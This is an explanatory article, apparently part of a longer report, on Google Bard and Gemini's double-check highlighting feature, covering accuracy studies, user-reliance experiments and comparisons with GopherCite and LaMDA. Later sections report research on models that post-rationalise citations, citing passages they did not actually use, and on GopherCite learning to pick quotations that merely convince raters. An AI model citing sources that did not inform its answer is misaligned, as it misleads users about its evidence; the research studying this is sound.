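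Sametinger and colleagues concluded that the colours might not be a good indicator of accuracy, because they also depend on how accurate the web pages are. They still thought the feature could encourage users to verify what they read. Their result fits the cautious account of orange that Hsiao gave to Albergotti better than Krawczyk's description of a model that admits its mistakes. The published counts combine both kinds of orange, so it is unclear for how many of the 185 statements the search found a page that disagreed and for how many it found nothing.

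Four errors are far too few to measure recall. A check that caught half of all errors would miss four in a row about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If the check had marked 16% of the statements orange at random, all four errors would have stayed green about half the time (0.84⁴). The result is what one might expect from a check that cannot find errors, but it doesn't rule out one that finds half of them. Both calculations assume that the four errors were independent, but the researchers asked everything three times, so Gemini may have repeated a mistake.

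Some of the answers counted as errors may also have been wrong only by European rules. The researchers connected through New, York, but their fact sheets followed European rules. The American label for the drug trametinib required refrigeration, while the European label at the time specified room temperature. Sametinger and colleagues mentioned a chatbot answer that recommended refrigeration, contrary to their fact sheet. If that was Gemini's answer, Search could easily have found American pages with the same advice, and green would have been the correct colour under Google's definition.

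A bigger problem is that 857 green and 120 orange highlights, together 46% of the total, went ungraded because the fact sheets did not cover their subject. Sametinger and colleagues attributed such statements partly to the chatbots' tendency to add clinically irrelevant detail. But an interaction that Gemini had invented between a drug and a fruit would also have been missing from the fact sheet, so the grading could have missed the kind of hallucination for which Google most needed the orange highlight. At the extreme, if all 120 ungraded orange statements were false, precision would rise from zero to 39%.

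The article does not give a separate accuracy figure for unhighlighted text. Errors may have been more common there, since Gemini's answers as a whole had an average accuracy of 97.6%, compared with 99.7% for graded highlights. This is only weak evidence, because the first figure is an average across answers, with short and long answers counted equally, while the second is based on a count of highlights.

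Gemini's more common fault was leaving things out. On average, its answers contained 69% of the points on the fact sheets, and its answers about precautions were the most accurate but the least complete. Double-check could only colour what Gemini had written, so a patient could see a fully green answer that lacked an important warning.

### What an orange highlight is worth

Gemini was so accurate about these drugs that nearly every warning was bound to be a false alarm. The check would be more useful on a subject where the model makes more mistakes. Suppose the check highlights 1,000 statements, 50 of them false. Suppose it marks 16% of the true statements orange, as it did with the cancer drugs, and 60% of the false ones.

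Of the 950 true statements, 152 then turn orange and 798 turn green. Of the 50 false ones, 30 turn orange and 20 turn green. That makes 182 orange statements and 818 green ones. A user who checked the orange statements would find an error about once in six tries, compared with once in 20 for one who picked statements at random. About one green statement in 41 would be false.

The next table keeps the 16% and the 60% and changes only the number of false statements.

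| False statements per 1,000 | Orange statements | Share of orange that is false | Green statements | Share of green that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 164 | 4% | 836 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 182 | 16% | 818 | 2% |
| 200 | 248 | 48% | 752 | 11% |
| 500 | 380 | 79% | 620 | 32% |

The check is equally good in every row. What changes is the starting point, as a formula with odds makes clear:

odds that an orange statement is false = odds before the check × (recall ÷ false-alarm rate)

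Here recall is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate, the share of true statements that turn orange, is 0.16, so an orange highlight multiplies the odds that a statement is false by 3.75. If 50 of 1,000 statements are false, there is one false statement for every 19 true ones overall, and 3.75 for every 19 among those highlighted orange. A green highlight multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.84, or roughly halves them. That is reassuring if errors were rare to begin with, but in the last row nearly a third of the green statements are still false.

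This could explain why Newton and the Erlangen researchers got different results from the same button. Reviewers in 2023 found that Bard made mistakes very often, so an orange sentence had a fair chance of being wrong. In June 2024 Gemini made very few mistakes about well-documented drugs, and almost all the statements marked orange were true. The check need not have got worse. One orange sentence about Radiohead is too little evidence to settle the question, but a false-alarm rate that users could tolerate in 2023 would have become more of a nuisance as the models improved.

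The 60% recall is an assumption, probably a generous one for 2023 or 2024. EAVer, the verifier from 2026, flagged only about 60% of unsupported claims, and the older SAFE flagged about 35%. With SAFE's recall, only about 10% of the orange statements in the 50-error example would be false, instead of 16%. With a recall of 16%, the check would flag true and false statements equally often, so an orange statement would be no more likely to be false than any other.

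The false-alarm rate would also vary with the subject. Medical websites describe cancer drugs at length, so Search had plenty of text to match. It would find less about a village church or a minor novelist, so more true sentences would turn orange. If half the true sentences turned orange, only 30 of the 505 orange statements in the example would be false, or 6%, compared with 5% of all the statements. The warning would then be close to useless on a subject where the user might well want it.

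### Whether the linked pages supported the green sentences

A green highlight also came with a link, and a user might expect the linked page to support the sentence. Worledge and colleagues, at Stanford, tested this in August and September 2024. They gave the Gemini web app questions from four collections:

- real Google searches
- Google searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader
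- questions whose answers combine facts from several sources
- medical questions from consumers

The researchers ran double-check on the answers and kept only the green links. Paid crowd workers then read each sentence beside a passage of about 1,000 characters from the linked page and decided whether the page supported everything in the sentence.

Only 15.0% of the sentences that needed a source had full support, mainly because most of them had no green link. In a breakdown of 1,391 sentences, about 970 were orange or plain. The other 420 or so had a green link, and the linked page fully supported about 56% of them, partly supported another 29%, and did not support the remaining 15% at all.

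The software used to identify sentences that needed a source skipped instructions, including medical ones such as a warning against giving adult cough medicine to small children. Worledge and colleagues repeated the analysis with every sentence included, and the results were nearly identical.

The crowd workers were sometimes too strict. One rejected the link for a sentence about early Japanese comics because Gemini had called the picture scrolls "emaki" and the page called them "emakimono", a longer form of the same word. Worledge and colleagues reviewed 40 cases in which a worker had found that a green link supported nothing, and disagreed with the worker in 12. By their count, 28 of 244 green links, or about 11%, failed.

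In 21 of those 28 cases, the page shared keywords with the sentence but did not support it. In another six, the page was relevant but less specific than the sentence, and in one it supported the claim only if the reader ignored the context. One would expect the keyword matches from software that looks for text similar to the sentence, when it should check whether the text entails it.

Worledge and colleagues also built an after-the-fact check, in which GPT-4 wrote answers without sources and Google's check grounding service matched the sentences with passages from the web. The passages fully supported 43.4% of the sentences, nearly three times the share for Gemini. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the answers were different and two of the four question collections came with passages that contained the answer. Still, it suggests that support existed on the web for many of the sentences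 that Gemini left without a green link. Worledge and colleagues thought that Google might have limited the links to save time or to keep the page simple.

Gemini also gave each sentence at most one link, which is not enough when a conclusion depends on two pages. In one answer, Gemini stated that the director of *The Navigator: A Medieval Odyssey* was born earlier than the director of another film, but gave their birth years as 1956 and 1937, respectively. This kind of check could easily confirm both years but miss the false conclusion, because a search might not find any page that compares the two men.

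The Stanford and Erlangen figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. Sametinger and colleagues asked whether the green statements were true, while Worledge and colleagues asked whether the linked page supported them, and left orange statements out of their analysis. When a model is nearly always right, even a statement linked to the wrong page will usually be true. The 99.6% therefore mostly measures how accurate Gemini 1.5 Flash was about cancer drugs, and is weak evidence of how well the check compared each sentence with its source.

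An answer about a pop song shows how loose the match could be. Someone had searched for the singer of "will you still love me when i'm not young and beautiful". Gemini correctly named Lana Del Rey but gave the title as "Will You Still Love Me When I'm No Longer Young and Beautiful", a line from the chorus. The real title is "Young and Beautiful", but the sentence still got a green link. In the next sentence, which also got a green link, Gemini said the song came out in 2013 as part of the soundtrack for *The Great Gatsby*. The linked passage, from the song's Wikipedia article, confirmed that the song was on the soundtrack, but Worledge and colleagues judged that it did not support the claim that the song was released in 2013 as part of that soundtrack.

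## How readers respond to highlighted answers

Overreliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Google built double-check to reduce overreliance, but an orange highlight on a true statement could cause underreliance. For the colours to help, a user had to click the button, understand what each colour meant and often open the linked page.

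Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether Bard's or Gemini's highlights improved people's decisions. The available experiments used other systems with some of the double-check button's features, such as coloured text, a fact-check on request or a short list of links.

### Deciding to run the check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button underneath opened a Google search for the question, and participants could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

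Most people either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Eighty-two participants checked all six answers by opening web pages other than chatbots and AI summaries, and 63 checked none. Whether an answer was correct had no measurable effect on whether people checked it. People were more likely to check if they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, and less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported low trust because they had just caught the chatbot making mistakes.

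In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found a similar split in an experiment with 2,159 Americans. Everyone saw the same 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants could click a button to see a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5. Just over half of them clicked for most of the headlines, averaging 36.7, while the rest averaged 7.5. They clicked about as often for true headlines as for false ones.

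Bard's double-check also ran only when the user clicked a button. If Bard's users behaved like the people in these two experiments, some would have checked nearly every answer and others hardly any, and neither group would have singled out the answers with errors for checking.

### Reading the colour

The best evidence that colour can help comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). Participants chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business, looking for the one with more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 participants used either an ordinary search engine or a tool built on the language model GPT-3.5.

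The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. About 93% of the people with the search engine still chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the language model. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable, so those who were misled seem not to have noticed.

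The second experiment added colour highlighting and had 120 participants, who all used a tool built on the older GPT-3. One group saw figures in green if the model had given them a probability above 50% and in red otherwise. Another group saw only the red highlights, and a third saw no colour. On a pair chosen to cause errors, 26% of the people without colour chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red.

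The colours helped mainly because they prompted people to ask again. On the difficult pair, people who saw no colours made 2.2 queries on average, compared with 3.6 for those who saw both colours and 3.0 for those who saw only red. But of the 31 people in the two colour groups who began by asking for the whole comparison in one query, only 15 asked a meaningful follow-up question.

Green highlighting seems to have added little, since the gap between 58% and 53% is about two people in a group of 40. But Double-check produced mostly green highlights, at least in the Erlangen study of cancer drugs.

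Spatharioti and colleagues also gave their highlights advantages that Bard's lacked. The highlights appeared without a click and were based on the model's own probabilities instead of a web search. The researchers chose a pair on which the model was likely to be both wrong and unsure, and they gave the model the correct measurements for any follow-up query, so anyone who heeded the red highlighting could easily reach the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to accurate warnings, but it cannot show how they respond to less accurate ones.

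*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool closer to double-check. Inspired by Gemini's button, it checks finished statements about data. The researchers tested its display on 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Each person rated ten statements, four of them false, about visitors to an online shop. One false statement said that the United States had over 2,000 times as many visits as Colombia, when the real figure was 1,844 times.

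A third of the participants saw only the statements, and another third also saw the program code behind them. The rest saw each statement with a panel showing the steps of the calculation. For false statements, the claim and the conflicting part of the panel were marked in red. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

| Shown with each statement | True statements | False statements |
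|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Highlights and calculation steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

In an experiment by Law and colleagues, people who saw only the statements rated the false ones as slightly more accurate than the true ones. With highlights and calculation steps, people told true from false almost perfectly. This is a very large effect, but the highlights were always right, and nobody had to click to open the panel. The colour and the evidence also appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers noted that they had measured how accurate the statements seemed to people, not whether people made better decisions.

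In the headline experiment, DeVerna and colleagues showed one group ChatGPT's fact-check for every headline. ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines and gave no firm verdict on the other two. It confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, called four false and gave no firm verdict on the other 13.

Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false was 12.75 percentage points lower among people shown its fact-checks than among people who saw none, a fairly small effect (0.38 standard deviations). Belief in the two false headlines on which ChatGPT had given an uncertain verdict was 9.12 points higher (0.22 standard deviations). Overall, the group shown ChatGPT's fact-checks became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. In another group, fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

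The four rejected headlines come closest to testing how readers respond when a true statement is highlighted in orange, a kind of false alarm that occurred in Erlangen.

The rise in belief after an unsure verdict is harder to explain. ChatGPT often wrote that the event in the headline was possible but that it had no information about it. Some people may have remembered only that the event was possible, and so taken a caution as mild support. Orange highlights on statements that Search found nothing about could have the same effect, although a warning colour probably makes this less likely. The finding rests on only two headlines and on an analysis the researchers had not planned.

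None of these researchers asked people what they thought Bard's colours meant, so it is unclear how many users misread them. Even specialists simplified Google's definitions. Law and colleagues described Gemini's feature as highlighting accurate facts in green, which is more than Google claimed.

### Opening the linked page

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how links affect people's reliance on an answer. The researchers asked 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them answers from an invented chatbot called Theta, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with three links, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with both and some with neither.

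When answers had no explanation, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. Adding an explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links therefore helped people rely on Theta more selectively, though people still accepted most of its wrong answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one every time links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not fully explain the difference. Even these people got nearly two-thirds of these questions wrong, although the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate. Gemini's green links were less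 dependable, as the Stanford study found.

Links also made people more confident in their answers, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, average confidence was 4.92 out of 7 with no links and 5.43 with links. Some participants said that having sources made an answer more credible. A green highlight with a link could have a similar effect on someone who never opens the page, but nobody seems to have tested this.

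Kim and colleagues also found that people sometimes caught errors without any links. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is about half. When a wrong answer came with an explanation that contradicted itself like this, 69.7% of people agreed with Theta, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. This suggests that pointing out a conflict could help, as it seems to have done in Law's experiment. But only three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

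In *When the source is a bot*, Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) observed and interviewed 30 adults who used Microsoft's Bing Chat in the summer of 2023. Bing Chat searched the web and cited its sources. Participants often checked whether it had summarised a source correctly, but did not look for independent sources that agreed. Some relied on recognising a source's name instead of evaluating the source.

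Readers who mistook a page linked by double-check for Bard's source might have trusted the rest of the answer more than it deserved. A familiar name in the pop-up could also have reassured readers, even if the page did not support the sentence.

More searching does not always lead to better answers. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people four health questions and a screen with web search on one side and a chatbot on the other. On two questions, nearly everyone ended up with the correct answer. On the other two, the share of correct answers fell from 64% to 36% and from 59% to 14%. Confidence rose on all four questions, including from 2.09 to 5.50 out of 7 on whether traction helps lower back pain, the question with the larger fall in correct answers.

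In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, visiting more web pages was not associated with higher accuracy, but consulting other AI tools was. The researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results, and the chatbot's wrong answers were common mistakes from those results. For the question of which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito and the right one was a tigress from Champawat. Because such mistakes were common in the search results, a web check could easily have highlighted them in green.

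### The designers who copied the button

*UXer-AI Collaboration Process for Enhancing Trust* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of what users thought of Bard's check. In the study's two workshops, 42 designers of apps and websites tried to improve Netflix's mobile app with AI tools, including Bard. The experienced designers worried about hallucinations but often did not know how to check for them, and they welcomed Bard's "Google it" function when they discovered it. Some junior designers found the AI's answers persuasive enough to trust, while others knew about hallucinations but considered checking a nuisance.

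The researchers then built a prototype that included a copy of Bard's check, which they called "double check". The copy used blue instead of Bard's green and red instead of its orange, but the researchers described red as marking only missing evidence, not contradiction. The prototype also had a check that compared an answer with a company's own documents and another that compared answers from several chatbots.

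Twenty practitioners used existing chatbots to choose a problem with Netflix's design, then repeated the task with the prototype. They rated each on five criteria, including trust and efficiency, for a total between −5 and 5. The average total was −0.1 for the existing chatbots and 3.65 for the prototype. Everyone used the prototype second, when they already knew the task, and the people who ran the study had also built the prototype. Participants gave most of the credit to the comparison with company documents, so it is unclear how much the copy of Bard's button contributed.

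These ratings show that the designers liked being able to check answers, but not whether checking improved their decisions, because the researchers did not assess the quality of the choices. Spatharioti and colleagues measured both accuracy and satisfaction, and their results give no sign that people preferred the more useful display. Colour more than doubled the share of correct choices on the difficult pair, yet people with both colours rated the search experience at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for people without colour, a difference that was not statistically significant.

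### Arguments for and against the highlights

The main argument for highlights is that they direct attention to the sentences that most need checking. The SUV experiment is good evidence of this for warnings that appear automatically and are usually right, but it is weaker evidence for the button, because users had to choose to click it before they saw any highlights.

By a rough calculation, users would investigate about 16% of errors (0.54 × 0.60 × 0.48). This assumes that people run the check on 54% of answers, the rate at which DeVerna's participants clicked when judging whether headlines were true. It also assumes that the check turns 60% of false statements orange, the generous figure used earlier, and that users follow up 48% of those warnings, as 15 of the 31 people did in the SUV experiment. The rates come from three different systems, and the true share could be higher because people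 who choose to run a check may be more willing to act on it.

Highlights may also save time, since searching for every sentence by hand is slow, and several of Yoon's participants said that the prototype saved them time. But nobody seems to have timed people checking the same answer with and without highlights. In the SUV experiment, people with colour took longer over the difficult pair because they made more queries. The extra time was worthwhile, but people with both colours were also slightly slower on the two easy pairs, where there was little to correct.

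Readers may misread the highlights in three ways, taking green as proof, orange as refutation and plain text as safe. The headline experiment gives some evidence that they could misread orange this way, because people believed true headlines less after ChatGPT had judged them false. However, ChatGPT gave its verdicts in words, and a colour might have a stronger or weaker effect.

That readers may trust wrong information because it isn't highlighted is so far only an inference. In the SUV experiment, the group with red highlights saw the model's higher-confidence figures as plain text, but the researchers did not report how people treated plain figures that were wrong. Double-check left more room for this mistake because its plain text included parts it had not checked.

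A green highlight on a false statement is probably the most harmful case, and its effect on readers is largely untested. Law's highlights were never wrong, and ChatGPT did not call any of the false headlines true. The four false statements highlighted in green in Erlangen show that such errors do happen. People in Law's experiment rated true statements much higher when they came with highlights and evidence, so a green highlight probably also makes some false statements more convincing.

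*Google Bard*, an entry in Microsoft's design guidelines, discusses the notice on Bard's home page that told users to double-check its responses. It warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's users. Google does not appear to have published such a test of double-check, which could show people the same answers with and without colours, include some false statements marked green, and count how many they accept.

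## How checking afterwards differs from training a model to quote evidence

Double-check compared an answer with the web only after Bard had written it. Eighteen months before Google launched the button, its sister company DeepMind had published *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). The paper described GopherCite, a language model that starts with the evidence and gives each answer together with a passage quoted from a web page.

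### How GopherCite answered a question

GopherCite sent the user's question unchanged to Google Search and fetched the top results. It then wrote many candidate answers, up to 64 in the tests, each based on the text of one page. Each candidate contained a short answer, the page's title and a quotation. While the model wrote the quotation, the software allowed only words that continued an exact passage from the page. This prevented GopherCite from inventing quotations, though it could still choose a bad one.

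A smaller language model, called a reward model, scored the candidate answers, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The researchers could also set a minimum score, and if no candidate reached it, the system replied "I don't know".

Paid raters compared about 33,000 pairs of answers. They judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the answer they preferred in each pair. Menick and colleagues trained the reward model to predict these judgements, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to make GopherCite write answers that the reward model scored higher.

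An answer could be plausible or supported by its quotation without being both. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wears its seeds on the outside. The quotation supported this, but the reply was not plausible, presumably because it didn't explain why. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave an exact date in 1977, which was plausible but unsupported because the lines it quoted contain no date.

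### The same question with each system

One test question was where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated. GopherCite answered western Asia and quoted a page on the history of goats, according to which people domesticated goats from a wild ibex there. Raters found the answer both plausible and supported.

Suppose someone had asked Bard the same question and one sentence of its reply had placed the goat's ancestors in North Africa. The user would have had no warning without clicking the button. After a click, Search might have found the page about western Asia, and the sentence would have turned orange, but its wording would not have changed.

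If Bard had instead written "western Asia", the sentence would probably have turned green, perhaps with a link to the same page that GopherCite quoted. The two screens would then have looked much alike. But GopherCite had the page in its input while it wrote, whereas double-check found the page after Bard had finished its answer.

### LaMDA searched before showing its draft

LaMDA, the model family behind Bard at its launch, fell between these two designs. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a research version that wrote a draft, searched for evidence and revised the draft before the user saw anything.

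When a researcher asked LaMDA about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft answer said that she was one of the artists who had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This was almost certainly false, since Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. LaMDA then searched for the two names together. The results included nothing about an influence on Miró, but they did include the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. LaMDA replaced the Miró claim with one about flower arrangement and added the web address of the source.

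LaMDA removed the claim about Miró because the search found nothing to support it, though no page had contradicted it. Double-check would probably have marked the sentence orange for the same reason, but would have left it in the answer.

LaMDA learned this procedure by imitating crowd workers, who read its statements, decided which needed a source, ran searches and rewrote the statements to fit the results. In a test on 784 turns of conversation, known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world, and LaMDA gave a web address in 65% of the cases that called for one. It is unclear whether Bard kept this step, and Google had replaced LaMDA with PaLM 2 by the time double-check appeared.

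| | GopherCite | LaMDA's research version | Double-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When evidence enters | Before the answer | After a draft, before the user sees it | After the user has the answer |
| Can evidence change the answer? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What training rewarded | Answers that raters found plausible, supported and preferable | Searches and rewrites like those of crowd workers | Not disclosed |
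| What the user sees | An exact quotation and the page's title | A web address | Colours, and usually a link after another click |
| Can the system abstain? | Yes, if every score is too low | It can drop a claim, but has no set threshold | No, although it can leave a statement uncoloured |

### How often the quotations held up

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 short factual questions that people had typed into Google and on 121 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The table shows how many answers raters found both plausible and supported.

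| Version | Factual questions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after training on good examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| One answer, after reinforcement learning as well | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best-scoring of many candidates | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, attempting only 70% of questions | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Answers and passages chosen by people | 83.5% | Not available |

Choosing among many candidate answers improved the results more than reinforcement learning did. On the factual questions, the best version was trained without reinforcement learning.

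Abstaining also withholds good answers. When GopherCite attempts 100 factual questions, it gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. When it attempts only 70 of them, it gives about 63 good answers and seven bad ones, so it withholds about 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. The tradeoff is better for explanations, where it withholds about 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones. An orange highlight leaves the answer in place, so the reader still gets the good answers but also the bad ones.

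In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) considered the 80% figure hard to interpret. The DeepMind researchers had kept only 115 of their 307 factual questions. Raters could skip items, and a question was kept only if raters had judged an answer to it from every system in the comparison. If the raters tended to skip difficult questions, the 80% figure is too high.

DeepMind soon extended the method to conversation with Sparrow, a chatbot presented in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Sparrow wrote its own search queries and produced four replies with evidence and four without. Reward models then picked one of the eight, so Sparrow could give evidence for a question about the Earth's radius and none for "How are you?". Raters judged 78% of its replies with evidence to be plausible and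 supported. Glaese and colleagues cautioned that such replies are not necessarily correct.

### Supported answers can be false

An answer can be supported by evidence without being true, as Menick and colleagues found when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were true and informative. The original Gopher model, which gave no evidence, gave true and informative answers 21.2% of the time.

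GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page that mentioned the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them", based on a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations were exact and raters accepted both answers as supported, even though the answers presented an advertising slogan and the plot of a novel as fact.

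The researchers thought that the format encouraged such answers. Hardly anyone writes a page to explain that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so a model has little to quote in support of the true answer. Many articles debunk the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and GopherCite answered that question correctly. Double-check also depended on written evidence. It would probably have coloured "Red Bull gives you wings" green, since many web pages repeat the slogan.

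Training GopherCite on human judgements added another risk, because the raters and the reward model saw the answer and the quotation but not the rest of the page. The model therefore learned to pick quotations that would convince someone who had read nothing else. Menick and colleagues warned that it could cherry-pick, for example by quoting one study when several others had failed to replicate it. They suggested using a second model to look for evidence against the answer.

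Optimising for the reward model's score may have had side effects. On the explanatory questions, the version with reinforcement learning gave fewer plausible answers as the number of candidates grew. One guess is that the reward model was selecting well-supported answers that did not quite suit the question, like the one about strawberries. The overall score at 16 candidates was still the best in the test.

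Double-check had an advantage over GopherCite, at least in its design, because Google built it to show pages that contradicted an answer as well as pages that supported it. GopherCite looked only for a passage that agreed with its answer.

### Why a supporting page may not be the source

Google cautioned that its links may not have informed Bard's answer, so they offered corroboration but did not show where the model got a statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "corroborative attribution" for finding sources that support a statement and "contributive attribution" for identifying the sources the model drew it from.

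For a simple fact, corroboration may be all the user needs. If a reliable page says that goats came from western Asia, it hardly matters whether Bard used that page. It matters more when the reader cannot easily judge whether the page supports the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) gave law and medicine as examples, because the documents are complex and a reader may have to trust that the system used them properly. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also influenced it, so they consider citations that a system adds afterwards unfaithful by design.

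It is tempting to assume that GopherCite's quotations do show provenance, since the model had the page while it wrote. But GopherCite wrote its answer first and its quotation second. Menick and colleagues expressed this as a product of two probabilities:

P(answer, quotation | question, pages) = P(answer | question, pages) × P(quotation | answer, question, pages)

The second factor is that the model may choose a quotation after it has settled on an answer. It could have drawn on its training to write that goats came from western Asia, then looked for a sentence that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Menick and colleagues said that their method did not try to guarantee that the quotation showed why the model had given the answer.

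### Testing whether models use the pages they cite

Nobody appears to have tested GopherCite for post-rationalisation, but researchers have tested later models that cite retrieved passages as they write. Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to do this. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The added phrase gives no information, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably just matching words.

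Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was chosen at random, and in 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but had not cited.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, they asked the model who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

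This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control confirmed that the planted words had caused the change. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, partly because Khan and Bhuyan included answers that did not repeat the phrase in their total. Doing the same for Command R+ would lower its rate only to around 40%, so the rest of the gap must come from differences between the models or the set-ups.

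Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. These models switched citations about as often as the original did. GopherCite's training instead rewarded convincing support, but neither method rewarded a model for quoting the page it had actually used.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document, and copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which ones changed its decision to cite. An important signal was simply that the same name, "Uganda", occurred in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer mattered less.

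Van Dort and Heuss strengthened the relevant parts of the model by 20%, which restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out and hardly changed its answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes in this model. The questions were very simple and followed one pattern, so larger models answering harder questions may work differently.

A misplaced citation does not prove that the answer came from memory. The Qwen model may well have learned about Ledger from the right article and then cited the wrong passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly where an answer came from. They picked a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had used the passages if it now gave the false fact,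 and had relied on memory if it still gave the original.

Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory rather than from the passages. Citations did not help identify these answers, because in the four larger models 89% to 100% of them carried one, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Software that judges entailment did no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart.

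Within the Qwen family, reliance on memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, which had only 14 billion parameters. Today's commercial chatbots are much larger and have memorized more, so their rates could be higher. But in about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the false date and the one from its memory, and flagged an apparent error in the source. The smaller models almost never did this.

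The test works by making the passages conflict with the model's memory. In ordinary use the two mostly agree, so a reader can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used. A quotation from a page the model read before answering is therefore fairly good evidence, but not proof, that the answer came from that page. A double-check link is found after the answer is written, so it isn't evidence of where the answer came from.

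### Comparing citations made during and after writing

Bohnet and colleagues compared systems that search before they answer with systems that answer first and then search. For 1,000 questions that people had put to Google, five raters judged whether the chosen Wikipedia passage fully supported each answer. The researchers also used the full question set to measure how many answers exactly matched a reference answer.

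| System | Supported by its passage | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Searches first, answers from the top passage | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| Searches first, answers from 50 passages | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Answers first, then searches | 55.6% | 49.5% |

The system in the middle row did better than the answer-first system on both measures, so there need not be a trade-off between support and accuracy. Comparing only the first and last rows suggests one, with early search improving support but making the answers less accurate. Exact match is also a rough measure, because some reference answers were out of date and some questions had several good answers.

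The systems differed in model size and training as well as timing. The answer-first system used PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and gave it a few dozen worked examples for each question. The search-first systems used a model with three billion parameters, trained on the full question collection. The comparison still shows that a small trained model with good search can give better-supported answers than a very large one that looks for support after answering.

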